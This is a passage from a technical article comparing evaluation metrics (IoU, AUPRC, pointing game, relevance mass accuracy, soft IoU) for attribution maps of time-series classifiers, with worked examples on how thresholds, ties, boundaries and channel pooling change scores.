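| Pointing game | hit | miss | hit |
| AUPRC | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Soft IoU | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The pointing game uses only the highest point of the map, so it is equivalent to precision with k = 1, averaged over a dataset. It does not require the map to cover the region, which is an advantage when the classifier needs only part of the pattern, but a single stray spike can turn a hit into a miss. Results from Dumpis and Virtanen suggest how much this can matter. They compared integrated gradients with a network that was trained on the same clip-level labels but directly predicts which sounds are present in each short frame. The average IoUs were close,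 at 0.39 for integrated gradients and 0.42 for the network, but their pointing game scores were 82.6 per cent and 97.3 per cent.

Arras and colleagues introduced relevance rank accuracy with a benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what material a small cyan sphere is made of. The known region is the object or objects the question is about. If that region contains k pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it, which is the same as precision at the matched cut. Baer's xaitimesynth package includes relevance rank accuracy and does not list IoU, but users can convert each series' score p to IoU with p/(2 − p).

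Arras and colleagues criticise IoU because it favours maps that cover the whole object, when a classifier may rely on only part of it. Relevance rank accuracy has the same limitation at the matched cut, although they say it avoids it, because the two measures order maps identically there. If a classifier uses only steps 46 to 50, Map C is an excellent explanation, but its rank accuracy is 0.37 because the cut forces 15 irrelevant steps into the highlighted set.

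Their other measure, relevance mass accuracy, avoids the problem. It divides the total attribution inside the region by the total attribution in the whole series. Map C scores 1 because all its attribution lies inside the region. For Map A, the attribution inside is 10 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 50 and the total is 70, so it scores 0.71.

Kim and colleagues add the same quantity to their evaluation, which they call attribution focus level, because a cut discards the attribution values. Suppose a map has a value of 3 at each of the 20 steps in the region, 2.9 at each of 20 steps in an irrelevant pattern elsewhere, and 0 at all other steps. The IoU at the matched cut is 1, but only 51 per cent of the attribution lies in the region. Kim and colleagues compute one score for the relevant objects and another for the irrelevant ones, which distinguishes attribution on a distractor from attribution spread thinly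 over the background.

A weakness of mass accuracy is that it depends on the scale of the values as well as their order. Squaring every value in Map A leaves its ranking and IoU unchanged but raises its mass accuracy from 0.71 to 0.81. A method that produces a few very large values therefore has an advantage if they fall inside the known region. Small positive values spread over a long background can also add up to a large share of the total, even when they are too small to notice on a plot.

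AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, uses the whole ranking of time steps but ignores the sizes of the attribution values. Baer and colleagues treat the map as a ranking that should put the region's steps first. They lower the threshold through every distinct attribution value, compute precision and recall at each one, and take the area under the resulting curve. They then rescale the area so that 0 corresponds to a random ranking and 1 to a perfect one.

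The unscaled values in the table use a slightly simpler method, which averages the precision at the rank of each region step. Map A's top ten steps are all in the region, so the precision is 1 at each of them, and the other ten region steps are at ranks 21 to 30. Map B's top ten steps are all outside the region, and half of the region steps are at the very end of its ranking. The AUPRC is 0.80 for map A and 0.25 for map B, even though their IoUs are equal.

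Ties can also distort AUPRC. Map C has only two distinct values, so its curve has one point at recall 0.25 with precision 1 and another at recall 1 with precision 0.2. The trapezoidal rule, which Baer and colleagues use, joins these points with a straight line and gives an area of 0.70, well above the 0.48 obtained when ties are ordered randomly. Their maps come from gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which seldom produce exact ties, so ties probably don't distort their results. For sparse masks, averaging over random orders would be better.

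Soft IoU keeps the idea of intersection over union but removes the cut. It requires map values between 0 and 1. At each step it takes the smaller of the map value and the region value (1 inside the region, 0 outside), and it adds these up as the intersection. The larger values add up to the union:

soft IoU = Σ min(aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, gᵢ)

aᵢ is the attribution at step i and gᵢ is the region value. Since gᵢ is either 0 or 1, the score equals the attribution inside the region divided by the sum of m and the attribution outside it. Dividing Map A by its maximum of 4 gives values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The attribution is then 12.5 inside the region and 5 outside it, so the score is 12.5/(20 + 5), or 0.5.

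*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) uses soft IoU to evaluate a network trained to produce masks for an image classifier. Soft IoU suits this method because the network's masks are nearly binary. It is a poor choice for most attribution maps, because a map must be close to 1 throughout the region to score well. Halving every value in Map A cuts its score from 0.5 to 0.28 without changing what the map shows.

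Stalder and colleagues also scored a mask that marks the entire image as important. On one photograph dataset it scored 33.7 per cent, while Grad-CAM scored 28.8 per cent on the same images with one of their two classifiers. They acknowledge that IoU can favour very large masks. Because it can rank a mask that covers the whole image above Grad-CAM, IoU is a poor measure of explanation quality.

*Attention IoU* (2025) proposes a version of IoU for comparing two graded maps. It uses products instead of minima and divides each map by its total, so multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change the score. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. For a known region with sharp edges, however, an ordinary threshold is easier to interpret.

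For a planted pattern, AUPRC and relevance mass accuracy together seem more informative than any single overlap score. AUPRC shows whether the steps in the region rank first, and mass accuracy shows how much attribution falls outside the region. IoU at the matched cut is easier to explain, and its counts are easy to check by hand.

### A different measure with the same name

Some papers on time-series explanations report an IoU that doesn't involve a known region. In *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers*, Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues (2022) compute a separate map for each class the classifier could have chosen, then measure how much the predicted class's map overlaps the others. A lower IoU is better in this case.

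The DEMUX method is based on the idea that an explanation should show what sets the predicted class apart. Fur is evidence that a photograph shows an animal, but it does not help distinguish a dog from a wolf. Similarly, a stretch of an ECG that matters equally for every diagnosis does not explain why the classifier predicted a heart attack. DEMUX therefore learns maps for all the classes together and penalises time steps that are important for more than one of them.

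Doddaiah and colleagues threshold the maps at values from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. At each threshold, they divide the number of time steps highlighted in both maps by the number highlighted in either. The score is the area under the resulting curve. On ECG5000, a heartbeat dataset with five classes, DEMUX scored 0.24 per cent for a fully connected network and LIME scored 29.9 per cent. DEMUX's training directly penalises this kind of overlap, so its advantage is unsurprising.

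A low score does not show that a map highlights the right region. Two maps that highlight different stretches of pure noise have a between-class IoU of 0. Maps that highlight almost nothing can also get low scores. Dynamask had the lowest overlap on one of the datasets, at 0.27 per cent, but scored only 0.05 on a perturbation test whose best possible value is 1. DEMUX scored 0.58 on the same test. Doddaiah and colleagues suggest there is a trade-off between the two measures.

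With only two classes, the between-class IoU can depend entirely on how signs are handled. The two probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and their gradient maps are exact opposites. Taking absolute values makes the maps identical, which gives an IoU of 1. Keeping only the positive parts leaves them with no shared steps, which gives an IoU of 0. Neither value depends on whether the maps highlight the pattern at steps 41 to 60.

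## Choosing how many points count as highlighted

The matched cut highlights as many time steps as the known region contains. People who read attribution maps for ordinary series don't have that number, and many evaluations choose the number of highlighted steps, k, differently. The choice of k can change which of two maps scores higher.

### How k limits the score

If k differs from m, the size of the known region, even a perfect map cannot reach an IoU of 1. The number of shared steps, h, can be no larger than the smaller of k and m. Since IoU = h/(k + m − h) rises with h, it peaks when h equals that smaller number. The denominator then equals the larger of k and m, so

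highest possible IoU = min(k, m) / max(k, m)

In the 100-step example, m is 20. A map that ranks all 20 region steps first scores 0.5 at k = 10, because it can highlight only half the region. It also scores 0.5 at k = 40, because 20 of the 40 highlighted steps must fall outside the region.

Suppose two maps, D and E, explain the same prediction. Map D has its ten highest values at steps 51 to 60, which is half of the region, and ranks most of the other half low. Map E has some steps outside the region among its highest values, but its top 40 steps include all 20 in the region.

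| k | Highest possible IoU | Map D: region steps found | Map D: IoU | Map E: region steps found | Map E: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.33 | 14 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.50 |

Map D scores higher at k = 10, and Map E scores higher at k = 20 and k = 40. Each map reaches the highest score possible for a given k once, Map D at k = 10 and Map E at k = 40. Map D is better for someone who wants a few reliable time steps, and Map E is better for someone who wants the whole pattern. If the classifier recognises the pattern from steps 51 to 60 alone, Map D is also more faithful, although it scores lower at the matched cut.

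### Cuts based on rank

The matched cut has the advantage that a perfect map always scores 1. In the ECG evaluation by Suh and colleagues, k grows with the number of abnormal beats in a strip, so strips with one abnormal beat and strips with five have the same maximum score. But the cut also gives every method the size of the known region, so a map that spreads high values well beyond it is not penalized as long as the values inside the region are higher.

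For example, the map from the previous section, with values of 3 in the region and 2.9 in an irrelevant pattern, has an IoU of 1 at the matched cut. A cut at half the maximum would highlight both and give an IoU of 20/40, or 0.5.

Kim and colleagues saw the same thing when they added irrelevant objects to an image. The share of attribution on the relevant object fell, but the IoU at the matched cut hardly changed.

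The obvious alternative is to highlight a fixed share of the series, which requires no knowledge of the region. *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification* (2023) cuts every image map at the same percentile, so all the maps highlight the same number of pixels. This compares methods fairly, because they all have the same maximum score on any one image, but that maximum varies between images with the size of the object. The paper counts a map as successful if its IoU exceeds 0.2, so by the formula above, no map can succeed on an object smaller than a fifth of the highlighted area.

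A fixed share causes the same trouble when researchers compare datasets. If Xie and colleagues had highlighted the top 20 per cent of each 128-step series, or about 26 steps, the highest possible IoU would have been 0.62 in the dataset with one 16-step motif and 0.81 in those with two. (They do use a 20 per cent share on real recordings, where they have no known regions, but to choose which steps to keep when they retrain a classifier.)

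Dumpis and Virtanen tried every percentile from 1 to 99 on their sound clips. Integrated gradients had its highest average IoU, 0.39, at the 56th percentile, which keeps 44 of the 100 frames in a clip. At the 80th percentile, which they describe as the common choice, it scored 0.34.

The sounds last between 0.25 and 4.2 seconds. A quarter-second sound covers about three frames, so at the 56th percentile its IoU cannot exceed 3/44, or 0.07, while a 4.2-second sound can reach 0.95. Differences in duration may partly explain why the average IoU is 0.67 for electric shavers and 0.20 for dishes. Dumpis and Virtanen suggest that the classifier retains only the most informative moments of a sound, which could also be true.

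The best percentile also differs between methods. The network that predicts sounds frame by frame from clip-level labels did best at the 43rd percentile, with an IoU of 0.54. A second version, trained on the exact times of the sounds, reached 0.65 at the 28th. The paper's main comparison gives these networks only 0.42 and 0.45, against 0.39 for integrated gradients. It presumably applies the same percentile to all three methods, and that percentile is the best one for integrated gradients. If each method used its own best percentile, the gap between integrated gradients and the first network would be 0.15 instead of 0.03. This weakens the paper's conclusion that integrated gradients comes close to a network built to locate sounds.

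### Cuts based on attribution values

A threshold on the values lets the map determine k. Most of the common rules come from work on images.

*Salient Object Detection* (2014), a survey of methods for finding the most noticeable objects in a picture, describes a threshold of twice the map's mean. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a method related to Grad-CAM, sets the threshold at half the map's maximum and repeats the measurement at 0.3 and 0.7 of the maximum.

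Otsu's method picks the threshold that maximizes the variance between the two resulting groups. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) compared it with two fixed brightness levels and a clustering algorithm, and found it the most robust on six benchmarks. But that paper asked image generators to draw high-contrast masks, so most pixels were probably close to black or white. Many attribution maps have no clear gap between high and low values. Otsu's method also splits a map of pure noise into two groups, so it can't identify maps that highlight nothing in particular.

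Map A from the previous section shows how much the results of these rules can differ. Its values are about 4 at steps 51 to 60, about 2 at steps 61 to 70, about 1 at steps 41 to 50, and almost zero elsewhere. The known region is still steps 41 to 60. The last two columns of the table show the results after squaring every value, which does not change the ranking.

| Rule | Steps highlighted | IoU | Steps highlighted after squaring | IoU after squaring |
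|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the mean | 30 | 0.67 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Above twice the mean | 20 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Above half the maximum | 10 to 20 | 0.33 to 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Otsu's method | 20 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Top 20 steps | 20 | 0.33 | 20 | 0.33 |

Half the maximum is about equal to the values at steps 61 to 70, so tiny differences determine how many of those steps count. Squaring lowers the score under the first rule and raises it under the second and fourth. Some attribution methods produce more peaked maps than others, so scores under every rule except the cut by rank partly reflect the shapes of the methods' value distributions.

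The results in *SVD-Fusion CAM* follow the same pattern. On the full set of photographs, where objects cover 44 per cent of the image on average, methods with diffuse maps have the highest IoU at all three thresholds (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 of the maximum). On objects that cover less than a tenth of the image, the paper's compact map leads at 0.3 and 0.5 but falls behind at 0.7, where the highlighted area shrinks to a small patch around the peak. The paper attributes its low IoU on the full set to large objects and a fixed threshold, not to a fault in its maps. That may be right, but it also means that IoU on the full set is weak evidence of which map is best.

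### Intervals that the explainer chooses

Some explanations already specify which points are highlighted. In *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a language model that accepts audio to explain why a recording was fake and give the time range of the suspicious part. Their recordings come from PartialSpoof, a dataset in which only some stretches of speech are synthetic and the labels mark their exact times.

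The language model received only the audio in the baseline setting, and in the others it also received summaries of attribution maps from one or more deepfake detectors. Li and colleagues scored the predicted time ranges by IoU and by containment, the share of recordings in which the predicted range lies entirely inside the synthetic stretch.

| Input to the language model | IoU | Containment |
|---|---|---|
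| Audio only | 0.269 | 0.049 |
| Audio and integrated gradients | 0.224 | 0.482 |
| Audio and plain gradients | 0.239 | 0.489 |
| Audio and LIME | 0.157 | 0.811 |
| Audio and four methods, one detector | 0.242 | 0.492 |
| Audio and all methods, three detectors | 0.134 | 0.295 |

The audio-only setting had the highest IoU and the lowest containment. Li and colleagues explain that its intervals were far too wide. IoU penalises intervals that are too wide, but no more than those that are too narrow. In the 100-step example, an interval that covers the entire series has an IoU of 0.2, and so does an interval from step 41 to step 44. Only the narrow interval helps the reader locate the evidence, because it marks a real part of it.

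Containment separates these two cases but has the opposite bias, since a single time step passes if it falls anywhere in the region. The figures for LIME suggest that it scores highest on containment largely because it highlights few points. When an interval lies entirely inside the region, its IoU is the fraction of the region that it covers. With 81.1 per cent of intervals contained and an average IoU of 0.157, the contained intervals covered at most 0.157/0.811, or 19 per cent, of the synthetic region on average.

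Containment is also all or nothing, so an interval that overshoots the region by one step counts the same as one that misses it completely. Reporting precision and recall would avoid both problems.

These scores reflect the combined performance of the detector, the attribution method and the language model's reading of the map. Li and colleagues think the score dropped to 0.134 with three detectors because the language model had trouble reasoning over so much evidence, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the additional maps were worse.

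### Windows and tied values

Methods that score whole windows routinely produce tied values. If occlusion masks non-overlapping windows of 15 steps, all 15 steps in a window get the same value. *CoLaX* (2026) computes Shapley values for segments of a series and gives each time step the value of its segment. When the cutoff for highlighting falls inside a segment, the attribution map doesn't show which of that segment's steps to highlight.

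Suppose that occlusion divides the 100-step series into windows of 15 steps, the last one shorter. The window covering steps 46 to 60 has the highest value, followed by the one covering steps 31 to 45. This is a good result because both overlap the known region. The matched cut takes all of the highest-valued window and needs five more steps from the window covering steps 31 to 45, where only steps 41 to 45 lie in the region.

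A program that breaks ties by taking the earliest steps adds steps 31 to 35, which gives an IoU of 15/25, or 0.60. One that takes the latest steps adds steps 41 to 45, which gives an IoU of 1. With random tie-breaking, the IoU averages 0.72.

The average number of hits over random orders, which were also used for Map C, can be calculated directly. If r more steps must be chosen from a group of b tied steps, and g of the b steps lie in the region, the group adds r × g/b hits on average. Here that is 5 × 5/15, or about 1.7. Using this average gives the exact average precision and recall but slightly underestimates the average IoU, because IoU is not linear in h.

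The average doesn't show how much the score depends on luck, so it helps to report the lowest and highest possible scores as well. A range of 0.60 to 1.00 shows that the windows are too coarse for the region.

Another option is to cut only between groups of tied values. In the example, highlighting the first window gives k = 15 and an IoU of 0.75, and highlighting the first two gives k = 30 and an IoU of 0.67. Neither IoU depends on tie-breaking, but k no longer equals m and differs between methods. Baer and colleagues treat ties similarly when computing AUPRC, adding tied steps to the curve together.

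Overlapping windows produce fewer ties. If the window moves by one step at a time and each time step gets the average value of the windows that cover it, most steps will have different values. This requires about 15 times as many classifier runs in the example, and it also blurs the map.

The handling of ties and the choice of cutoff matter a good deal for GroupSegment-SHAP because Kim and Park give all the cells in a block the same value. They do the same within each unit of the comparison methods. They report an IoU over cells for their synthetic data, but the paper gives no rule for deciding how many cells count as highlighted. Readers would have to look for it in the released code.

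The missing rule could change the result completely. In the Single setting, again assuming equal blocks, the relevant block has 60 cells. One method might give the highest value to exactly this block, while another might score whole time steps and correctly rank the block's 20 steps first.

With k = 60, the block method has an IoU of 1. The time-step method can highlight only five complete steps of 12 variables each. These include 15 relevant cells, so its IoU is 15/105, or 0.14. With k = 240, a fifth of all cells, both methods highlight the relevant block and 180 other cells, so both have an IoU of 0.25. Changing k alone can therefore turn a large advantage for the block method into a tie.

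### Reporting more than one cut

*From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), a study of how researchers score predicted image masks, points out that a metric's name often doesn't identify what a paper reports. The same formula can yield the score at one cut, the score at the best cut, the average over many cuts or the whole curve, and each measures something different. Maps D and E illustrate this. The figures below assume that region steps fall in random order between the three cuts in the earlier table, and that Map D's last eight region steps are scattered over ranks 41 to 100.

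| Summary | Map D | Map E | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU at the matched cut | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Best IoU of the three cuts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Average IoU for k = 1 to 20 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average IoU for k = 1 to 40 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| AUPRC | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Each map can be scored at the threshold that gives it the highest IoU. *Rethinking Localization Map* (2020) computes the IoU of an image map at many thresholds and reports the highest value and the threshold at which it occurs. According to the paper, a high optimal threshold is good because it means that the object stands out clearly from its background. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* interprets its ECG maps in the same way and treats an optimal threshold near zero as a sign that the map marks the whole signal as relevant.

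This is a useful warning sign, but the threshold depends on the scale of the values. Squaring a map that runs from 0 to 1 moves an optimal threshold of 0.5 to 0.25 without changing the ranking of the time steps. The best IoU is also optimistic, because finding the best threshold requires the known region. It is fairer to choose the threshold on one set of series and report the score on another.

Averaging IoU over many values of k avoids choosing a single cutoff, but someone still has to choose the range. In the table, Map D has the highest average if k stops at 20, and Map E does if k goes up to 40. A range that runs to the end of the series gives a lot of weight to large values of k, where every map's IoU approaches m/T. Even a perfect ranking averages only 0.42 over all 100 values of k, and this maximum changes with the size of the region.

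*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* instead uses the area under the curve of IoU against value threshold. The thresholds span a range of only 0.9, so a perfect map has an area of 0.9. The paper then measures "threshold bias" as the percentage difference between this area and the IoU at a single threshold. A map with the same IoU at every threshold would therefore show a bias of −10 per cent instead of zero. Dividing the area by 0.9 would fix this small flaw.

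The larger problem is that an area over value thresholds also depends on the scale of the values. Map B from the previous section has its highest values just outside the region. Squaring its values doesn't change the ranking of its points, but it cuts the area from 0.14 to 0.07.

AUPRC is the best single number of the group because it depends only on the ranking and always has a maximum of 1. But it can give nearly equal scores to maps that a reader would find very different. Maps D and E score 0.64 and 0.65, even though the ten highest-ranked steps are all correct in one and only six are correct in the other.

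AUPRC and IoU can also rank methods differently. On the Distractor dataset of Xie and colleagues, the explainer FIT has a higher AUPRC than TimeX (0.578 to 0.555) but a lower IoU at the matched cut (0.462 to 0.481). The IoU scores vary by about 0.03 between random seeds, so the difference in IoU may well be noise. Readers of a paper that reported only one of these measures would not see that the ranking is uncertain.

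Plotting the full curve of IoU against k for each map preserves the most information. It shows where two maps' scores cross, and readers can find the score for the number of steps they would look at. It does not show the size of the attribution values, and a paper that compares ten methods on several datasets has no room for all the curves. Averaging curves over series with different region sizes also combines scores that have different maximums at the same k.

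Plotting the score against k/m solves this last problem, because the highest possible IoU is then the same for every series at a given k/m, apart from rounding. Values of k from half the region's size to twice its size would cover most practical uses. The scores at k = m/2, k = m (the matched cut) and k = 2m fit in an ordinary results table and would be enough to show the reversal between Map D and Map E.

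## Region boundaries, units of explanation and the spread of credit

An attribution map can highlight the right number of steps in nearly the right place and still get a low score. The score depends on where the known region starts and ends, on the unit that receives credit (a time step, a cell, a patch or a segment), and on how a method spreads credit within that unit.

### Shifted and padded boundaries

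Suppose that the known region and the highlighted set are both unbroken blocks of L steps, and that the highlighted block starts d steps late. The two blocks share L − d steps and together cover L + d, so for any shift up to L

IoU = (L − d) / (L + d)

| Shift d | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2 steps | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 5 steps | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
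| 10 steps | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

A method that is always five steps late scores poorly on short patterns and well on long ones. IoU stays at or above 0.5 only if the shift is at most a third of the region's length, or six steps for the 20-step region in the 100-step example. A shift lowers IoU more than an error of the same size at one end, because it misses steps at one end and adds wrong ones at the other. A block that stops five steps short of a 20-step region still scores 15/20, or 0.75, and one that runs five steps too long scores 20/25, or 0.80.

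For intervals of any length, *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics* (2026) computes the overlap as the earlier of the two end times minus the later of the two start times, or zero if that is negative. The formula is for times in seconds. With numbered steps, a program has to add one to each length, because steps 41 to 60 are 20 steps but 60 − 41 is 19. Without this correction, shifting the 20-step region by five steps gives a score of 0.58 instead of 0.60.

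Errors in the known region affect the score in the same way as errors in the map. In ECGs sampled at 250 readings a second, the hand-marked ends of T waves vary by about two steps between leads. If a T wave lasts 40 steps and its mark is shifted by two, a map that locates the wave exactly scores 38/42, or 0.90.

Padding the annotated region lowers the IoU more. Suppose an annotator marks five extra steps on each side of a 20-step pattern, to be safe. A map that highlights exactly the pattern then has an IoU of 20/30, or 0.67. The matched cut lowers the IoU further because it forces the map to highlight ten more steps. If the map ranks everything outside the pattern at random, only about one of those ten will fall in the padding, and the IoU drops to about 0.55.

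### Patterns that fade inside their windows

Planted regions have exact boundaries but can still be too wide. Baer and colleagues plant four kinds of pattern in windows of 30 or 60 steps and always mark the whole window as the known region. One pattern is a Gaussian pulse whose width parameter σ is a sixth of the window length L. The pulse is above half its maximum height over 2.355σ, or 0.39L, and falls to about 1 per cent of that maximum at the ends of the window.

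A map that highlights only the part of the pulse above half height has an IoU of about 0.39. Yet that part contains about 90 per cent of the pulse's energy (the sum of its squared values), which determines how easily a detector can tell a known pattern from this kind of noise. In both pulse datasets, one class has a pulse of height 2 in a 60-step window and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the pulse is smaller than typical noise wherever it is below half height.

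The other patterns fill more of their windows. The table counts the steps in a 60-step window where the size of the pattern is above half its maximum.

| Pattern | Steps above half height | IoU if a map highlights only those |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift in level | 60 | 1.00 |
| Sine wave with a period of 10 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Straight rise from zero | 30 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian pulse | 23 | 0.38 |

(The pulse scores 0.38 here instead of 0.39 because the window has whole steps.)

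The matched cut doesn't help much. It adds 37 steps to the 23 in the centre of the pulse. If the map ranks the rest of the 150-step series at random, about 11 of the added steps fall in the window, and the IoU is again about 0.39. So a lower score on pulses than on level shifts is not, on its own, evidence that an attribution method handles pulses badly.

A classifier might use the faint ends of the pulse too, so the narrower region isn't necessarily the right one. Reporting both would be sensible. Baer's xaitimesynth package can plot the pattern separately from the background, so a user should be able to mark the steps above half height easily.

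### The right time but the wrong channel

In a multivariate series, the known region can consist of whole time steps or of channel-and-time cells. Suppose a series has 100 steps and six channels, and the class pattern occupies one channel at steps 41 to 60. A map that highlights all six channels equally at those steps has an IoU of 1 over time steps. Over cells, its IoU is only 0.17, because 20 of the 120 highlighted cells are in the known region. If the map is cut to 20 cells to match the size of the known region, with ties broken at random, its IoU over cells averages about 0.09.

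Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, found that many attribution maps have this fault. Most of their synthetic series have 50 steps and 50 channels, with the evidence in a known set of cells. The basic design adds 1 to these cells in one class and subtracts 1 in the other. Other designs move the evidence, shrink it, or restrict it to a few steps or channels. Ismail and colleagues combined their designs with seven kinds of background to get 70 datasets, trained four types of network, and applied ten attribution methods. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95 per cent.

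One study computed precision and recall over cells, then separately over time steps and over channels. A time step counts as informative if any channel contains evidence at that step, and a channel counts if it contains evidence at any time. The attribution methods scored better on time steps than on channels. On channels, recall was very high and precision very low, because an attribution map that gave one channel a high value at some step usually gave nearly all the others a high value too. The type of network affected the scores more than the attribution method did.

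The fault depended on how the network received the data. When an image network treated the whole grid as a picture, its maps highlighted the right cells. A temporal convolutional network slides filters along the time axis and mixes all channels at once, and its maps highlighted the right cells only when Ismail and colleagues reshaped the series into a single channel. They do not establish the exact mechanism. Some of the misplaced attribution may accurately reflect the network, since a trained network can keep small weights on channels that contain only noise.

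Temporal saliency rescaling scores time steps and channels separately. It masks each time step in turn and scores the step by how much the whole attribution map changes. For steps that score above a threshold, it then masks one channel at a time to score each channel. The final value of a cell is the product of its time-step and channel scores.

Rescaling plain gradients on a temporal convolutional network raised the AUPRC from 0.331 to 0.399 when the evidence was a fixed box in the middle of the series, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the box moved. The maps are still poor despite these improvements. Rescaling also takes a lot of computation, because a series with 50 steps and 50 channels can require up to 2,550 extra attribution maps.

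*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) changes the classifier instead. It trains the network to keep its output similar when the features with the smallest gradients are masked, and tests the result on the same benchmark. Transformers were still the hardest networks to interpret.

A score over time steps alone cannot detect this problem. *CoLaX* accepts multivariate series, but its known regions and maps have only one value per time step. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* keeps the ECG leads separate but computes IoU only within the leads that the expert named, so that unmarked leads don't distort the score. That is reasonable if the expert didn't annotate the other leads, but if the expert considered a lead irrelevant, a map can put half its attribution there without lowering its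 score.

When an attribution map has a value for each channel at each time step but the known region marks only time steps, a program has to pool the channels, and the pooling rule can change how the steps rank. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026), which uses attributions to decide which channels or time points to keep, takes the average. Suppose that at step 50 one of six channels has an attribution of 0.6 and the rest have none, while at step 10 all six have 0.15. Averaging ranks step 10 higher, 0.15 to 0.10, but taking the maximum ranks step 50 higher, 0.6 to 0.15. Averaging penalises evidence confined to one channel, and that evidence may well be the most useful kind to find.

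Pooling across leads can also raise scores. Menadjiev and colleagues explained the predictions of a one-lead and a three-lead classifier on the same 20 heartbeats. For the three-lead classifier, they summed the attributions across leads and compared the sum with the union of the expected regions. The AUPRC was 0.514 with one lead and 0.745 with three, but they warn that part of the increase comes from pooling and that the two figures are not comparable.

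### Patches, segments and a common grid

Many explanation methods assign credit to units larger than a single data point. AnchorMoE, by Xie and colleagues, computes one contribution per class for each patch, a short window that spans every channel. These contributions therefore cannot show which channels held the planted pattern.

Patches also blur boundaries in time. Suppose a program divides the 100-step series into 16-step patches. The known region, steps 41 to 60, overlaps two of them, steps 33 to 48 and steps 49 to 64. If both patches count as the known region, a method that picks them has a patch-level IoU of 1. Over time steps, the same answer has an IoU of 20/32, or about 0.63.

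The reverse case is more worrying. A map might highlight only steps 33 to 40 and 61 to 64, all outside the pattern. Averaging within patches gives the two patches that contain these steps the highest values, so the patch-level IoU is 1 even though the IoU over time steps is 0.

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) averages maps over each patch to compare methods that score single steps with its own method, which scores patches of varying length. It then deletes patches and measures the loss of accuracy, so it doesn't need known regions. Averaging puts sparse maps at a disadvantage. In a 16-step patch, a value of 1 at one step and 0 at the others averages about 0.06, so the patch ranks below one with a value of 0.1 at every step.

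To convert credit from large units to single steps, a program can either copy the full credit of a segment to each of its steps, as *CoLaX* does, or divide the credit among them. Suppose that the known region is a segment at steps 41 to 60 with a credit of 3, a short background segment at steps 1 to 5 has a credit of 1, and everything else has none. Copying gives each step in the two segments 3 and 1 respectively, and the matched cut finds the region exactly. Dividing gives them 0.15 and 0.20, so the cut takes all five background steps and only 15 from the region, and the IoU falls to 15/25, or 0.60. Copying ranks steps by the importance of their segment and dividing ranks them by importance per step, so neither rule is wrong.

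Kim and Park distribute each unit's attribution uniformly over its cells, which suggests that they divide it by the number of cells. They report both the overlap over cells and "Player IoU", which apparently counts whole blocks of related variables over a segment of time. The table gives averages over their three synthetic settings.

| Method | Unit that receives credit | Cell IoU | Player IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
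| GroupSegment-SHAP | Block of variables and time | 0.403 | 0.538 |
| SequenceSHAP | Subsequence | 0.324 | 0.503 |
| TSHAP | Sliding window | 0.085 | 0.118 |
| WindowSHAP | Fixed window | 0.085 | 0.115 |
| TimeSHAP | Time step | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| KernelSHAP | Cell | 0.080 | 0.293 |

KernelSHAP ranks last over cells and third over blocks. A plausible reason is that it estimates 1,200 values from a limited number of model runs, so each value is noisy, but the average of the 60 cells in a block is much less so. TimeSHAP gains little from switching to blocks because it scores whole time steps, and averaging over time can't distinguish the groups of variables.

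The choice of unit also affects the main comparison. Kim and Park's method beats SequenceSHAP by 24 per cent over cells, which is the figure they highlight, but by only 7 per cent over blocks.

They also tested whether the blocks need to adapt when the relevant variables change partway through a series. Recomputing the groups in each segment raised the cell IoU from 0.531 (reported spread 0.053) to 0.545 (reported spread 0.020) and took about 1.7 times as long. The gain is too small to show that adaptive blocks are better.

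### Spreading credit within a region

The GRAIL method of Menadjiev and colleagues allows a more direct test because it assigns credit to a region separately from spreading that credit over time steps. GRAIL treats named regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, as players in a Shapley-style game and computes their credit with Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players that belong to groups. It then divides each region's credit among its time steps, following a profile that leaves the total unchanged.

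Menadjiev and colleagues compared six profiles for spreading a region's credit over its steps. The uniform profile gives every step an equal share. Two occlusion profiles, with windows of one and six steps, give more credit to steps where masking the window changes the output more. GRAIL's default mixes the six-step profile with a uniform floor of 0.25, so every step in a credited region gets some credit. The last two follow the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, respectively.

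Faithfulness here is the rank correlation between a region's credit and the change in the model's output when a plausible generated signal replaces that region. On synthetic series, the six profiles varied widely in localization but had the same faithfulness to three decimals, 0.620 when the program supplied the true regions and 0.582 when GRAIL had to find them.

| Profile | Synthetic, supplied regions: AUPRC | ECG, supplied regions: AUPRC | ECG, supplied regions: pointing game | ECG, found regions: AUPRC | ECG, found regions: pointing game |
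|---|---|---|---|---|---|
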